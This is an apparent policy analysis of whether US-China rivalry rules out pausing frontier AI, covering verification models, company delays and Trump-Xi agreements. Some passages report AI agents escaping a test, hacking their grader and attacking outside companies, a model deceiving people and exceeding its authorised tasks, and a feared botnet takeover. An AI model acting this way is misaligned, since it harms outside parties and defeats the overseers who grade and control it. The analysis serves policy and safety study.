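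To find out when the agreement stops working, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. If the leader catches the follower in time, it restarts and both race. Let m be the average number of times per month that monitoring would discover a secret project, and w the number of months available to respond. The chance of not discovering it in time is e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay as long as

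1.0 + e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5

which means that m must be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w, or 0.383 ÷ w. But monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. So m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if

w ≥ 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months

The time available falls below 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. Changing the assumptions moves the date a lot:

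| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never works |

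Better algorithms would shorten the time further. Gan's pause would stop research on them, but a pause that covered only training runs would not. If compute quadruples and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. That is nearly as fast as doubling every three months, the case in which the agreement works for only 10.9 months. A pause could therefore last longer if it limited research as well as training, as Lifland argues it should.

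The model is also more optimistic than it looks. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating has only a 32% chance of catching it in time. That is enough for a government that calculates exactly as Gan assumes, but few presidents would sign a treaty on those terms. Raising the chance to 90% would take six times as much monitoring, which is about 3.5 times the most either country would pay for. Gan also counts only the financial cost of inspections and leaves out the loss of secrets that worries Coe and Vaynman.

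### When cheating would be decisive

In the main example, Gan assumes that cheating succeeds if the follower overtakes the paused leader. But if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits out a planned 36-month pause, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it no longer benefits from copying, and its own research is much slower. Cheating is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

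Two equal countries have no such cushion, because either takes the lead as soon as it cheats. Whether an agreement works then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, no agreement works at Gan's monitoring cost. If it takes 12 months, an agreement works for 12.4 months, and if it takes 18 months, an agreement works for 22.8 months.

A very dangerous race can also weaken an agreement. If racing is almost certain to end in catastrophe, a government that catches its rival cheating may prefer to stay paused, and the rival knows this. When Gan uses the scenario's estimate of an 80% chance of catastrophe from a race, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. It starts working then because safety research has made a race more survivable.

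### Plan A's five-year pause

Gan offers this as a test for Plan A but doesn't calculate whether the plan would pass. On the main example's assumptions it would not, since cooperation would become too expensive after about a year and a half of a five-year pause. Plan A also lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier before 2035, which would make the two countries more alike. For equal countries and a decisive lead of 12 months, Gan's formula for the time to respond becomes

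w = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d ÷ 12))

where d is the number of months since the pause began. This gives 3.9 months after two years, about one month after four, and 16 days at the end of the fifth. Inspectors would have to find a secret project, and governments agree on what to do about it, in little more than two weeks.

Besides inspections, Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side keeps its newest computers where the other could destroy them, so a country that broke the deal could quickly lose the machines it needed. This threat, which Gan's model leaves out, could make cheating much less attractive. But both governments would have to accept that a rival could destroy some of their most valuable infrastructure, perhaps because of a false alarm.

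Limiting the number of chips would be a less frightening solution. In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If both countries stopped adding compute during the pause, the response time would stay at 12 months in the main example. Companies would hate this, since they want new data centres to serve customers as well as to do research. Still, if compute doubled every six months during a five-year pause, it would grow about a thousandfold, and it's hard to see how inspectors alone could make that safe.

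### Tests of whether verification works

Governments and companies could learn a lot about detecting violations before anyone signed a treaty. The most useful experiment would be to have one team hide a forbidden training run in a working data centre while another tries to find it, and to repeat this many times. How quickly the second team finds the run matters as much as how often. On the assumptions above, if two equal countries were two years into a pause, inspectors would have to find a secret project in about seven weeks on average to have a 90% chance of catching it in time. They would also have to raise few false alarms, because each one could restart the race.

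The estimate that governments can find 98.5% of chips can also be tested. Auditors could pick several thousand chips at random from manufacturers' sales records and try to locate every one. If they could locate only 95% in the United States, where they would have the most help, the 98.5% estimate would probably be too high for the world as a whole.

Auditors could test whether they can verify limits on loss or capability by asking a company to make a strong model look weak, then checking whether their measurements detect the deception. If a few engineers could fool the auditors in a month, a government certainly could.

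The hardest test is whether American and Chinese inspectors can work in each other's data centres without learning too much. The two countries could start with a trial on old chips and harmless models, while security experts on each side tried to steal planted secrets through the inspection equipment. If the inspectors could reliably identify a forbidden training run and the experts failed to steal any secrets, AI would have an inspection method comparable to the X-ray machine used to check missiles at Votkinsk.

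## What attempts to slow AI have achieved

Companies and governments have already tried to slow AI down or make it safer, without waiting for better inspection methods. Their attempts test the claim that rivalry with China rules out a slowdown. If the claim is right, proposals that would shrink a country's lead should fail, and the people who reject them should do so mostly because of China. A proposal that fails because of American party politics or competition between American companies is much weaker evidence for the claim.

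### Appeals before 2026

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory in an open letter to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. No leading company announced a pause in response.

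Competition with China was a prominent argument against the letter. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, opposed the pause because he thought it would simply benefit China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the leading AI company, objected for other reasons. He said the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 yet anyway.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly endorsed a limit on what AI should do. It was easy to accept because neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The agreement included no inspections and didn't limit how quickly anyone could develop AI.

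The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, several Chinese scientists, and Americans as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The heads of the leading American AI companies did not sign, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea. The Chinese signatures are evidence that the worry extends beyond the West, but those scientists don't set China's policy.

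### Amodei's case for slowing down

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Its reason was that recursive self-improvement, which it said had not happened yet, might arrive before most institutions were ready. Anthropic did not promise to begin a slowdown.

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in "We Must Pace the Frontier", which gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked outside companies. He describes the agents as a fanatically devoted group that tried to hack the program grading them, with some agents sacrificing themselves so that others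 could succeed. Nobody was hurt, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be valuable. This is a good argument about alignment research, but a weaker one about other uses of a pause. For instance, governments could have used six months in 2023 to work on inspection methods, which are still not ready.

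Amodei's plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He does not treat China as a reason to do nothing, but he does treat it as a limit on how much the United States can do alone. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes his warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Huamani and Chan describe three kinds of agreement that he thinks the United States could seek with its rivals, from the easiest to the hardest:

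1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons
2. testing of models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body
3. a speed limit on AI that improves itself

He argues that the speed limit would do little strategic harm, and compares it to treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other. Simple arithmetic supports this as long as both sides comply. If China is three months behind and both countries drop to half pace, China needs six months to reach today's American level instead of three. The United States keeps its lead, and both countries get more time for safety work.

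### Support and objections

Altman called the plan for embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt it too. He welcomed federal safety standards but said his company didn't need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law before acting. Huamani and Chan also report that OpenAI put off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Musk also backed slowing down, but he had signed the 2023 letter and then started a new AI company within months, so his support is weak evidence of what he will do.

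Some of the opposition was about China. Trump replied to Amodei that whoever wins AI wins, and Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, but still accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

Other critics did not object to slowing down but did not trust the companies to manage it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race at the time and preparing to go public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. This objection would apply just as well if China had no AI industry. It is a reason for governments to set the pace, which the companies have so far set for themselves.

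### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

Within weeks, OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the 28 September Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

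Shelving a finished model is a sacrifice for a company competing for customers, and better evidence of restraint than an endorsement on social media. But the delay was short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a model also doesn't stop a company from training the next one. The episode shows that OpenAI will sometimes withhold a product it considers unsafe, but it is much weaker evidence that the company would slow its research.

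Both companies kept their promise on evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, including METR, each working within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Evaluators make it harder for a company to announce a slowdown and then quietly ignore it, though they do not slow development themselves.

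Anthropic announced its own delays on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by January. The company had also held back full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

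The second measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to stop a new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the period.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher. The postponement is shorter than the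 training delay because Anthropic's other research continues, and the January run will benefit from any better algorithms its staff find in the meantime.

The waiting period does more because it affects research directly. Lifland's estimates are medians with wide uncertainty:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
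| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The delays build up because each generation of models helps to make the next, and each starts helping later. But the waits don't simply add together, because researchers can still use the previous model in the meantime. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before the critical point. Six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks, and the true delay would probably be shorter. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new commitment, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

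As Häggström says, 14 days is far too short to solve a difficult alignment problem. But this waiting period is the first time in this record that a leading company has limited the use of its own models to speed up research, and Lifland values the practice it will give. A company that has never run one would find it hard to run a long one in an emergency.

Competition with China can't explain why Anthropic chose a 14-day delay when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 days. The Straits Times attributes the shorter delay to pressure from investors to keep up with competitors. Amodei also measures the downside of a delay by how far apart *American* companies are. Anthropic had just gone public, and its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is very weak evidence, but investors evidently did not treat a short delay as a disaster.

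Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that authoritarian states, including China, must not build it first. He also cites its benefits and believes that companies can build it safely. Lifland instead argues that the rivalry makes a deal with China necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

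Anthropic's strategy is to lead the industry and draw other companies towards safer practices, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that if Anthropic pushes its competitors to go faster for most of the year, a delay of a few weeks may only offset part of that effect. Mowshowitz does agree with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

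### Voluntary rules in Washington

The White House has repeatedly accepted safety measures as long as companies could decline them. In June Trump signed an executive order that lets companies volunteer frontier models for government testing, with a 30-day review period. He had withdrawn the order at the last minute a week earlier. Transformer describes the signing as a victory for Scott Bessent and other officials over David Sacks, who had tried to stop it.

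A month is a long time if China is only three months behind, so the order counts against the idea that Washington will tolerate no delay. But taking part is voluntary, and the review affects a model's release more than its development. The policy analyst Dave Kasten noted that Anthropic staff had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew it existed.

On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended with a set of agreements on AI, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala,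 *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

A draft bill in Congress from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have gone further by making frontier developers hire licensed auditors to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. The publication Transformer considered it the best AI safety bill so far but expected it to stall. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections. Many safety groups opposed the bill because it would override some state laws, while some senior Republicans wanted it to override more. None of these objections was about China. In June, OpenAI supported compulsory government tests but said the testers should not be able to block a model's release.

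### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The first meeting, in Beijing in May, produced no limit on AI development. The main agreements on AI came from the second, in Washington in late September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes two of them: a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel through which each government can alert the other to serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, and the dialogue is not a negotiation over whether to build AI that far exceeds people.

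CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

A quick message through a channel like this could prevent retaliation if an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing took it for an American attack. But the two governments have not publicly defined what counts as a serious incident or what they would have to disclose. It is unclear, for example, whether the United States would have had to report the July attacks by OpenAI's agents. The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

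At the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the clearest case in the record of a leader giving competition as the reason for refusing limits on AI. Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control.

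The third meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. According to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026), Xi promoted cooperation on AI in the days before the summit. At the summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

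They did reach an understanding on weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. His descriptions of the agreement, as AsiaOne quotes them, differ in scope. In one, people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Either version is broader than the Biden–Xi statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but harder to apply, because the two sides could disagree more easily about what counts as a major operation than about what counts as a nuclear launch.

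Bessent said this agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which helps explain why it was possible in the same week that Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained after the meeting.

Ten days before Shenzhen, France led a wider attempt. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories were the largest group of governments and companies to make joint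 promises in this period, but they did not include the United States or China, the two countries that matter most, or Google or Meta. Their absence is only weak evidence that they feared falling behind, because the text would hardly have slowed any of them.

### Which promises bind anyone

A commitment is more informative about a government's or company's priorities if breaking it has a cost. Few of the steps in 2026 meet that standard:

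| Step | Who could enforce it | What it delayed |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on two Anthropic models, June | The US government | Access to finished models, for a couple of weeks |
| Executive order on testing | Nobody | Release of models that companies submit |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Only OpenAI | One release |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Only Anthropic | One training run, by at least six weeks |
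| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Only Anthropic, though evaluators could expose a breach | Use of new models in capability research |
| White House accord and Paris Call | Nobody | Nothing directly |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Nobody | Nothing |
| US–China understanding on military decisions | Nobody | No AI development |

The US government imposed the only legally binding delay, the June ban, because it feared cyberattacks. It was therefore willing to hold back some of the best American models during its race with China when the danger seemed immediate and the delay was short.

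### How much of this China explains

The meetings between Trump and Xi can support either optimism or pessimism. An optimist can note that two bitter competitors identified several shared dangers and agreed to act on them within a few months. The Cold War offers some encouragement, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles nine years later. A pessimist can reply that none of the Trump–Xi agreements slows AI, and that AI may advance too quickly to leave nine years for building trust.

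Both are right about the facts, and the pessimist has the better evidence on the pace of development. Of Amodei's three kinds of agreement, the two governments have reached something like the first, but only on military decisions. They have discussed exchanging test methods but have not agreed to test, and they have no agreement on a speed limit. Neither government has had to give up a capability it wanted, so the steps they have taken are little evidence of whether either would accept a limit that required this.

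The record fits the weak form of the rivalry claim, that neither government will substantially slow its own companies while it thinks the other is racing. It does not establish the strong form, that even a mutual slowdown is impossible. To show that, one government would have to reject a limit that the other had offered and both could check. Neither has publicly offered one. At Shenzhen, Trump objected to international rules, while Xi asked for more coordination. Xi risked little by asking and might back down if Washington demanded inspections in Chinese data centres, but it has not done so.

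So far, competition among American companies has been at least as great an obstacle to their slowing down as competition with China. A law could change that by making every American company wait equally long. By Lifland's estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, which is within even the shortest estimate of the American lead. It would delay wider automation by three and a half to five months, which is longer than the shortest estimate of the lead but not the longest. If Congress required what Amodei recommends, the United States would therefore risk losing its lead but might keep it. If Congress refused because of China, that would be much better evidence that rivalry rules out slowing AI than anything the companies have done.

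Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The existing channel would be more useful if the two sides defined which incidents each must report. A joint commitment to test models before release would be the first sign that they are moving towards Amodei's second kind of agreement.
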